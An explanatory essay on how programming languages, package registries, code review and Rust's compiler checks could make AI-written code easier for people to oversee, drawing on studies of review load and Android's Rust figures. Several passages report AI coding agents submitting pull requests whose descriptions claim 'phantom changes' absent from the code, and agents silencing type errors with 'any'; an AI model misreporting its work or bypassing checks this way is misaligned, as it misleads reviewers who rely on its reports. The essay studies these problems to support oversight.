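# Redesigning software infrastructure so that AI-written code is easier to oversee

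## How code is written, checked and merged, and why AI authors strain the process

Software infrastructure is the set of shared tools that programmers use to write, check and distribute code: programming languages and their compilers, public collections of reusable code, automated test pipelines, and systems for reading each other's changes. Most of these tools were developed when a person typed each line and a colleague could read it before customers used it. AI models now write much of the code. An agent, meaning an AI model that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction, can produce changes faster than people can read them. Some programmers and researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the infrastructure should change to help people oversee AI-written code.

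Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts only lines merged to production. Anthropic's leadership has put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic sells Claude and uses it unusually heavily, so the share at an ordinary firm is presumably lower.

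### One change, from author to production

Suppose a company wants to charge a late fee on unpaid invoices: 1% of the invoice for each full day overdue, up to a maximum of 20%. An agent takes the task and writes a function, a named block of code that takes an input and returns a result, in the language TypeScript:

```typescript
import { parse } from "tidy-dates";

export function lateFee(invoice: any): number {
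  const due = parse(invoice.dueDate);
  const days = Math.floor((Date.now() - due.getTime()) / 86_400_000);
  return days > 0 ? invoice.total * 0.01 * days : 0;
}
```

The code counts the days since the due date (a day has 86,400,000 milliseconds) and multiplies to get the late fee. It reads well but sets no maximum, so an invoice 150 days late incurs a fee of 150%.

The compiler is the first check on the function. It translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it can reject code that breaks the language's rules. Many of those rules concern types, the kinds of value that a program handles, such as numbers, text or invoices. Static type checking confirms, before the program runs, that each value is used only in ways its declared type allows. Here `: number` declares that the function returns a number. If the agent had declared the invoice's type just as precisely, the compiler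 would catch a misspelt field, or a caller that passes in a customer by mistake. The agent used `any` instead, which switches that check off. Programmers call such a construct an escape hatch; the `unsafe` keyword in the language Rust is another. If this company's invoices hold the sum under `amount` instead of `total`, the compiler still accepts the function, and an overdue customer's fee comes out as "not a number".

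A strict language's compiler rejects many programs that a looser language would run. TypeScript is somewhere in between. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *A Language For Agents* (2026), people can often run TypeScript code that has failed the type check.

The `import` line brings in a package, `tidy-dates`, which is date-reading code that somebody else wrote (the package, like the rest of the example, is invented). Projects install packages from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package often depends on other packages, and all of that code usually runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it.

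The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for checks and approval before it joins the main codebase. The pull request shows the diff (the lines added and removed) and the author's description. Continuous integration (CI), an automated pipeline, builds the changed program and runs its tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test checks that a $100 invoice ten days overdue costs $10 extra, and it passes. No test covers day 21, which is to be expected if the agent that forgot the maximum also wrote the tests.

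Next comes code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or sends it back. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an informal, lightweight process. The reviewer gets oriented, inspects the change, discusses it with the author, and decides. Teams use review to catch defects, spread knowledge of the code, and mentor each other. After approval, someone merges the change, and the company releases it to production, where customers use it. The reviewer is probably the last person who could notice the missing maximum in `lateFee` before a customer does.

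### What the reviewer has to find out

A reviewer of this function needs answers to five questions. For each, some layer of the infrastructure could supply at least part of the answer without anyone reading the code.

| Question | Answer for `lateFee` | Layer that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do what was wanted? | No, the 20% maximum is missing | Tests, in part; a proof against a written specification |
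| What can it touch? | The clock, plus whatever the package touches | Effect signatures in the language; limits on the running program |
| Can it corrupt memory or crash? | It cannot corrupt memory by itself; it crashes if a caller passes no invoice | Language and compiler |
| What outside code does it bring in? | `tidy-dates` and everything that depends on | Package registry and installer |
| Who or what wrote it? | An agent, on somebody's instruction | A provenance record attached to the change |

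Code corrupts memory when it overwrites parts of the computer's memory that hold something else, and attackers can often exploit this. TypeScript is translated into JavaScript, which manages memory automatically, so ordinary code like `lateFee` can't corrupt memory. In C or C++, a reviewer has to watch for memory corruption throughout the code. If a language rules it out except inside escape hatches, the reviewer only has to find the escape hatches, which a text search can do.

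The header of `lateFee` doesn't show that the function reads the clock. An effect signature would, because it declares in the header what a function may access, such as the network, the clock or files. Ronacher sketches a language in which the header includes a note like `needs { time }`. If the compiler enforced such notes, for packages as well, a reviewer could see from one line that the function cannot send an email or open the customer database.

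Google's Go language already has tools for checking outside code. *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* (Balahan and Seroter, 2026) describes a public database that stores a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each package version, so nobody can alter a package unnoticed after release. A scanner also flags known security holes in the functions that a program calls. Both checks reduce the amount of code people have to read, but they don't establish that a new package is free of malicious code.

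Whether the code does what was wanted is harder to check than the rest. Almost everyone wants a program not to corrupt memory, so toolmakers can build that check once. But the 20% maximum exists only in somebody's head, or in a task description, until a person writes it down in a form that a machine can use. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from the code that does it, and formal verification is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Given the rule that the fee never exceeds 20% of the total, a verifier would reject `lateFee`. But if whoever wrote the specification also forgot the maximum, the proof could succeed. People therefore still have to review the specification, which is hopefully shorter than the code they would otherwise read.

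Reviewers need to know more than these five questions cover. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things that reviewers seek to know, seven of them from an earlier study of 900 review threads by Pascarella and colleagues. The eleven include whether a better solution existed, whether the change was necessary, and whether the author should have split it up. These are matters of judgement, closest to "what was wanted", and compiling the code can't settle whether a company should charge late fees. But much of what holds up agents' work is more technical. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that problems with testing, security and build configuration were more likely to block a merge than problems with documentation or style.

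### What an AI author changes

The most obvious change is volume. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines are a better measure of review load, the amount of human checking that proposed changes demand per reviewer, because somebody is supposed to read them. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found a review bottleneck after the adoption of agents, using data from 718 firms.

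Changes submitted by AI agents often have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular code repositories and found that only about 13,000, or 39%, had any recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those, humans alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so humans read more of these pull requests than the records show, but nobody knows how many more.

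Errors in AI-written code can also be hard to spot. The mistake in `lateFee` is in tidy, conventional code, and the faulty line looks like the lines around it. Heander and colleagues note that AI models present risky and harmless passages with the same confidence, so reviewers get no cue about where to look closely. When the researchers asked 17 developers to sort the challenges of reviewing such code, 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" went to problems of trust. The descriptions of changes can mislead reviewers too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including "phantom changes" that appear in the description but not in the diff. The rate is low, but a reviewer can't tell in advance which descriptions don't match the code.

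Reviewers also rely on what they know about their colleagues. Over months a reviewer learns that one teammate is careful with dates and another forgets edge cases, and reads their code accordingly. If something looks odd, the reviewer asks. Heander and colleagues argue that a model's competence is too uneven for reviewers to learn in this way, and that its explanation of its own reasoning may be fabricated. This seems right about current practice but a little too pessimistic about what is possible. An agent leaves a log of what it read, which commands it ran and which attempts it dropped, and few human authors leave anything comparable. Estes and colleagues judge that this log shows authorship directly and partly meets most of reviewers' other needs. Raw logs are too long to read during review, so they propose extracting short summaries with each item linked to a step in the log. They have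 not yet tested whether these summaries help reviewers.

Reviewers report that they have become more careful. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written changes less. If their doubts remained unresolved, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership would lead 29% to pause their review of an AI-written change, double the share for a human-written one.

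These statements about behaviour may not match what people do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. One experiment on single revisions is limited evidence about whole pull requests, but it suggests that telling people to be wary of AI code will help less than giving them simpler things to check.

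### Easier to oversee and easier to write

Code is easier to oversee when a person can reach the same assurance about it with less attention. The assurance has to stay the same because a team could also save attention by approving changes unread. Estes and colleagues plan to measure both review time and how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, which is close to ideal for evaluating any redesign. Collecting this data takes a lot of work because someone has to establish which changes were wrong.

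Making code easier for an AI to write is a different goal from making it easier to oversee, though the two are easily confused. Ronacher's essay is mostly about what helps agents. For example, models handle braces better than meaningful indentation, but a language that uses braces for this reason doesn't particularly help the reviewer. Some features help both, such as written-out types, which save the agent a lookup and the reviewer the work of figuring out what kind of value a complicated expression yields.

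Making code easier for agents to write does not always make it easier to review. In Ronacher's experiment with effect markers, when an agent starts using the clock inside a function, a formatting tool adds the missing markers to that function and its callers. This is convenient for the agent, but the markers don't block the change, so they help the reviewer only if the reviewer notices them in the diff. Strict type checking has a similar weakness. Its error messages let an agent fix its mistakes before anyone reads the code, which also helps the reviewer, unless the agent silences the error by writing `any`.

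### Three positions

Ronacher argues for building new foundations, on the grounds that today's languages sacrifice clarity for brevity to save typing, which matters less now that agents write code. The usual objection is that a new language lacks packages and that models have seen little code in it. Ronacher grants that models do better in languages they know, but replies that agents can now port missing pieces with little effort, citing an Ethernet driver that an agent rebuilt in JavaScript. The evidence comes from one experienced programmer's practice, and it bears more on whether agents can work in a new language than on whether one would help reviewers.

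Balahan and Seroter prefer to rely on strict tools that already exist. They argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to verifying it, and that Go's static types, single enforced format and built-in testing suit verification. Both work for Google, which makes Go, and their article offers no measurements of code review. It also claims that the compiler rejects uninitialised variables, but Go gives them a default value such as zero. Even so, the general argument holds, because a team can adopt stricter settings or a stricter established language now, with packages and trained staff available.

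A third option is to leave the tools mostly alone and let AI do the checking. *When AI builds itself* describes this practice at Anthropic, though it does not argue against better tools. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's codebase before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so catching a third is a real improvement, but roughly two thirds would still have passed. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up people's attention.

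The main disagreement is over what a reviewer may safely skip. A type checker gives the same result every time, so a reviewer can skip the narrow set of things it checks. An AI reviewer can be wrong, and one built on the same model as the author may share its blind spots. Yet an AI reviewer that has the original request could notice that `lateFee` ignores the 20% maximum, which no type checker will do unless somebody has written the rule into the types. A team can use both. In practice, the camps are divided by cost, because switching on an automated reviewer is cheap and moving a large codebase to another language has historically been very expensive. If Ronacher is right about how agents affect the cost of porting code, that gap is closing.

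## A company that doubled its pull requests, and what happened to review

A mid-sized software company let AI take over much of its code review while its engineers were doubling their output, and it shared the records with researchers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

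The unnamed company sells an online customer-support platform to businesses. It paid for two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and didn't limit their use. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored changes. The average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 in early 2025.

### Separating AI from everything else

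The doubling could have had other causes, such as pressure to meet the target. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests before they had the tools. So He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months, then subtracted the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

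Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests in the month before starting with AI and 26 in the month after, a rise of 30%. Over the same two months, colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The method puts that 10% down to whatever affected everybody and credits AI with the rest, a factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.18. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and a staggered one if people start at different times. As an equation:

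log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β · Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, γₜ is the effect of month t on all developers, and εᵢₜ is noise. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of using AI.

The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have moved in parallel with their colleagues'. The fact that adopters' output was not already climbing before they started supports this assumption. But some developers might have begun working longer hours or cutting work into smaller pieces to hit the target in the same month they started using AI. The study found little sign of either. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

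Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%. The effect grew with accumulated use, and the study's main estimate is that output reached about 1.46 times the baseline at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues can't say how much of it came from AI. Two stricter versions of the comparison give smaller effects for adoption, neither significant at the 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Reviewers had to deal with the pull requests whatever had caused them.

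### Twice the load per reviewer

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because more people were submitting changes and each submitted more. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The amount each reviewer had to read probably grew even more, because the typical pull request had also become longer.

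| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These are shares of a total that tripled. If the shares and the total start from roughly the same baseline, the number of pull requests that received a human review with comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

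Most of the extra human effort went into approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after carefully reading a good change, and the company's records don't show how often that happened. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports hearing that some reviewers now simply approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments on it. This evidence is anecdotal, but that habit would produce the same pattern.

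When people did engage with AI-authored changes, they took longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging or closing. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The researchers interpreted this as more engagement by reviewers, with no sign of more rework for authors. But the label wasn't assigned at random, so the differences may instead reflect developers giving the AI harder tasks.

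Changes that went through commented review became slower to merge and stayed slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these changes took more than about 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of edits) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Times across all changes came back down, but only because the company sent more work around its human reviewers, so a smaller share went through commented review.

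The careful before-and-after design covers only developers' output, not these review trends. Automated review reached the whole company at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the fall in human review was partly a management decision. Another company with the same increase in code could decide differently.

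### What flat reverts can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, though they should have risen if thinner review had let through much more bad code. Developers' own share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI, and AI-authored changes merged at the same rate as others.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-authored changes led to more bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a separately stored project) than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These authors were more active in general, and only slightly more so on bug fixes than on features.

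This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all the researchers conclude from it. But a change is reverted only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo it. The missing 20% maximum in `lateFee` would do no harm until a customer was three weeks late, and the customer might just pay. If somebody did complain, an engineer would probably add the maximum in a new change and leave the original in place. An undiscovered security hole, or a design that makes next year's work harder, doesn't affect the revert rate either. Agents also make fixes quicker to write, which may make reverts less common even if the code is no better.

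Less reassuringly, the study found that at April 2026 usage levels, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may be for old bugs that people finally had time for, or for new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Their follow-up check would miss a bug that a colleague fixed, or one that surfaced after two weeks.

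### One company and many others

This company is close to a best case for AI output, with unlimited tools, many new projects and eager management. He et al. therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so productive people may simply use the tools more.

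The gains also depended on the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. He and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the repositories' age or their technology. Stricter languages may have contributed, since the company's old core is in Ruby, which checks types only while a program runs, and some of its newer services are in TypeScript and Go. The study also measured how much developers submitted, which does not directly show whether reviewers found the newer code easier to check.

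Other companies report similar pressure. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites figures from Meta, where lines of code per change rose 106% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

Some firms have responded by putting more work into review. Chen and Stratton updated their study of the review bottleneck in November 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the new version covers 655 firms and finds that after a firm adopts agents, the time from submission to approval rises 56% and comments per change rise 39%. Firms also moved labour from coding into review. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, and withdrew the claim after reading these results. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics,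 as all of these do, may be more disciplined than most. Even so, 655 firms are better evidence about the typical response than the one company He and colleagues studied, which shows how far a firm can go in the other direction.

LeadDev, a media company for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from that answer.

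In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. "Review" can include a quick look, but the figure still suggests far more checking than the records He and colleagues analysed. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

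Adding AI reviewers may not reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) combined 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Use of AI review was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests, though the teams struggling most may have adopted it first, which would hide a real benefit. Developers there favoured giving review more resources, having authors do more of the checking before they submit, and directing reviewers to what matters most. Uber and others have built tools to direct reviewers in this way, some of which estimate the risk of each change.

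### Much more code, slightly more software

If human stages such as review limit how much software a company can deliver, writing code faster should increase finished software by less than it increases code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

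The gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing it. Developers who started using agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code, but opened only 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program). With autocomplete and fully autonomous agents added, commits rose 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on 50%, and releases 30%.

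Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at the stage itself. If the incoming material grows by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ measures how heavily the stage depends on incoming material. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of effort. Their data fit a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Once code is that plentiful, output rises in proportion to what the human stage can handle. In this model, a tool that let reviewers reach the same assurance in half the time would then raise output far more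 than another doubling of code.

The model fits the data, but the data do not show that review in particular is the bottleneck. Deciding what to build, testing it and launching it could also limit output. Many GitHub projects never publish a numbered release, and the sample leaves out most internal company software. Part of the shortfall also has causes outside programmers' work. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The firm-level data are more relevant to review. In the update that Woodruff describes, agents raised pull requests by about 36% and completed tasks by about 14%, and review, which comes between the two, took longer.

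### Perhaps the reading was worth little

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed blog posts and forum threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that some practitioners think human review of AI-written code may no longer be necessary. The company's record gives these sceptics a good argument. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, but reverts, merges and follow-up fixes stayed nearly the same. Even before the surge, half of all changes were getting a silent approval. If human review had been catching serious faults, its decline should have had some visible effect.

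The 655 firms complicate this because their reviewers read more strictly, and bug reports per developer also stayed about level. A sceptic can say that reading makes little difference, since bug reports stayed level whether reviewers read more or less. Woodruff concludes instead that agents sent worse code into review and reviewers kept the extra faults from reaching customers. Bug reports and reverts are too coarse to show which explanation is right.

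There are better reasons to doubt the sceptics. The company added AI review as it cut back human review, so its record is evidence about replacing human reviewers, not about removing review altogether. It also presumably exempted its safest changes from human review first, in which case it dropped the least valuable reviews. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes as a side effect of reading each other's changes. A team that loses this knowledge may not notice until something breaks and nobody understands the code, which could easily take longer than the ten months between the company's target and the end of the data.

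A company could do much to settle the question by picking low-risk changes at random to skip human review, then counting the faults that reached customers over the following year. Few companies could run this experiment, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

The sceptics are probably partly right. Approving a small, low-risk change without comment can't have been worth much, and CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most such changes at the company now ship without human review. But a team can only skip review safely if it knows which changes are low-risk, and 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

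## Android's move from C++ to Rust and its effect on code review

When reviewers don't know which changes need close attention, a stricter language can at least narrow down where one kind of fault could be. Android, Google's phone operating system, is a good place to check whether this saves reviewers work. For several years Google has written much of Android's new low-level code in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that C++ compilers accept. Google also kept writing C++, so its engineers were submitting changes in both languages at the same time. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared how the two sets of changes fared.

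### What the Rust compiler checks

This C++ code contains a memory error:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v = {1, 2, 3};
int& third = v[2];       // refers to the third item
v.push_back(4);          // adds a fourth item
std::cout << third;      // prints the third item, perhaps
```

A vector is a list that can grow, and it keeps its items in one block of memory. Here three items fill the block, so adding a fourth makes the program reserve a larger block, copy the items across and free the old one. The name `third` still refers to the old block. C++ compilers accept this, and a test could easily pass, because the program may still print 3 if nothing has overwritten the freed memory yet. In a larger program, that memory may hold other data by then, and an attacker may be able to choose that data.

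The same code in Rust does not compile:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let third = &v[2];
v.push(4);               // the compiler reports an error here
println!("{}", third);
```

Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, a teaching text that uses this example, gives the error message as "cannot borrow `v` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable". Each value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment a value can have several read-only references or a single reference that allows changes, but not both, and no reference may outlast the value. In the example, `third` is a read-only reference that the last line uses, so the program can't change `v` before then. Swapping the last two lines fixes the error.

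A reviewer of C++ can't always find this mistake in the diff, because the line that grows the list may be inside a function in another file. In Rust, a function that borrows a list to change it must declare this in its header, and the compiler checks every call against the header. The header must also make clear where a returned reference comes from. An example from Brown University is a function that takes a list of strings and a default string, and returns a reference to one of them. The compiler rejects the function until the programmer states whether the result could refer to the default, because if it could, the caller has to keep the default in memory for as long as it uses the result.

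These rules answer half of one of the reviewer's five questions about `lateFee`. They establish that code outside the escape hatches can't corrupt memory, but it can still crash. If a Rust program tries to read the tenth item of a three-item list, it stops with an error, called a panic, instead of reading whatever lies beyond the list. A Rust version of `lateFee` could also still lack its 20% maximum. A message published by Openwall (2026) describes an AI-assisted search of Rust projects that had confirmed 63 faults, including panics, by triggering each one in a running program. Two were in Rust image-processing code in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser.

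### Unsafe blocks as a guide for reviewers

Some correct programs break the borrowing rules. Suppose a function splits a list in two so that the program can change both halves at once. The halves don't overlap, so this is harmless, but the compiler can't tell and reports two conflicting references to one list. Nor can it check code in other languages, or code that controls hardware directly, and an operating system has plenty of both. For these cases Rust has the `unsafe` block:

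```rust
use std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut;

fn split(values: &mut [i32], mid: usize) -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    let len = values.len();
    let start = values.as_mut_ptr();
    assert!(mid <= len);
    // SAFETY: mid <= len, so both halves lie inside the list and don't overlap.
    unsafe {
        (from_raw_parts_mut(start, mid),
         from_raw_parts_mut(start.add(mid), len - mid))
    }
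}
```

Here `start` is a raw pointer, a bare memory address that the compiler doesn't track. The official Rust handbook lists five operations that the compiler permits only in unsafe code, including reading through a raw pointer and calling a function marked `unsafe`. The compiler still applies its usual checks to everything else in the block. By convention, the author adds a comment beginning with `SAFETY` to explain why the operation is sound.

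About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to Vander Stoep. A reviewer looking for memory-safety bugs can check the author's reasoning in those blocks and mostly rely on the compiler for the other 96%.

But the reviewer sometimes has to read more than the `unsafe` block. The block in `split` is sound only because of the assertion above it. If an agent later deleted the assertion as redundant, callers in the released program could write past the end of the list, and the changed line wouldn't mention `unsafe`. *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (2024) found related problems in Rust-based operating systems, including unsafe functions with no note of what callers must ensure. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) proposes standard tags for these conditions, which would give reviewers a fixed list to check.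 The tags cover 96.1% of the unsafe functions in Rust's standard library.

Ordinary code also calls unsafe code indirectly. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) cites earlier research in which 21–29% of Rust packages contained unsafe code, and about half of functions used it or could reach it through the functions they called. Reviewers have to trust that somebody has checked that code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using AI tools found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, including some that safe code can trigger. So a change with no unsafe block can still corrupt memory. That weakens Rust's memory-safety guarantee, but the fault is in a shared library, where one fix helps everyone who updates. Nobody would expect the reviewer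 of an ordinary change to find it.

### Google's review figures

Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's own platform developers, most of them Google software engineers and many of whom contribute in both languages. The comparison groups changes by size, from extra small to large, using the size classes of the review tool Gerrit. Rust code does slightly more per line than C++, which if anything puts Rust at a disadvantage when changes of the same length are compared. The volumes were also similar, with Google's developers adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android in the first three quarters of 2025, after subtracting deleted lines.

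| Measure | Rust compared with C++ | Where the gap was widest |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions per change | About 20% fewer | Larger changes |
| Time in review | About 25% less | Large changes, in 2024 and 2025 |
| Rollback rate | About four times lower for medium and large changes | Similar direction in every size class |

A revision is a new version of a change that the author uploads during review, often because somebody found a problem. A rollback is the same as a revert.

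The saving in review time varied with the size of the change. For all but large changes, Rust's review times were similar to C++'s or slightly shorter. The median pull request at the company that doubled its output was 61 lines, which is unlikely to count as large, so a team with changes of that size would probably save well under 25%.

The rollback figure is more impressive. Many faults never lead to a revert, but that could explain a fourfold gap only if Android's engineers were far more willing to leave broken Rust in place than broken C++. Avoiding rollbacks also saves work beyond the original review. Vander Stoep points out that a rollback can mean rebuilding a release, delaying other teams, writing a post-mortem and reviewing the repaired code again.

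These figures make sense if Rust authors fix more of their mistakes before they submit. The Rust compiler reports a dangling reference that a C++ author might learn about only from a reviewer and then have to fix in a revision. This moves work from the reviewer to the author, which is especially useful if the author is an agent that can easily compile and retry. Google's engineers also reported in a 2022 survey that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these describe the reviewers' own experience.

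### One near-miss in five million lines

Google adopted Rust for security, and the evidence of a security benefit is stronger. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 such vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

The Rust estimate is based on one potential memory-safety vulnerability, the only one Google had found in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. Unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, could write past the end of a buffer. Google fixed the bug before any public release. Android's memory allocator, the component that allocates memory to programs, would also have blocked an attack. It puts inaccessible memory around some allocations, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption, which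 helped engineers find the bug.

The Rust rate is based on a single bug, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at random, a count of one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Undiscovered bugs are a bigger worry, because people have spent much longer searching the C and C++ code. Even so, Android's Rust code would have to contain about 500 memory-safety vulnerabilities for Rust's advantage to shrink to a factor of ten.

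AI tools have made such searches much more productive since Google made its estimate. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in six months in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google had already tested heavily, compared with 37 for an established tool that feeds the engine generated programs. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that total covers all kinds of flaw and isn't broken down by language. A new count for both languages, after a year of AI-assisted searching, would be much more informative than the one from 2025.

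The 2025 figures also suggest that unsafe blocks have far fewer vulnerabilities than ordinary C and C++. If 4% of the 5 million lines are unsafe, those 200,000 lines alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities at the density of C and C++, but Google knew of one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because most checks stay on inside the blocks, programmers wrap unsafe code in small safe interfaces, and the blocks get extra scrutiny. Google can't yet say how much each factor contributes, but if the extra scrutiny explains much of the difference, marking risky code is an effective way to direct reviewers.

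### How much of the difference is due to Rust

Google didn't assign changes to Rust or C++ at random. Much of Android's C++ is older than its Rust, and a new C++ function often has to fit into an old C++ system. Newer code may be easier to change and review in any language. Vander Stoep's analysis focuses on new and actively developed code, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The developers may differ too, since people who volunteer to learn Rust could be more careful or more skilled than their colleagues. Google responds that many developers contribute in both languages. That overlap reduces the concern, but the two groups could still differ. A better test would compare each developer's Rust changes with the same developer's C++ changes. Google presumably has the data to do this.

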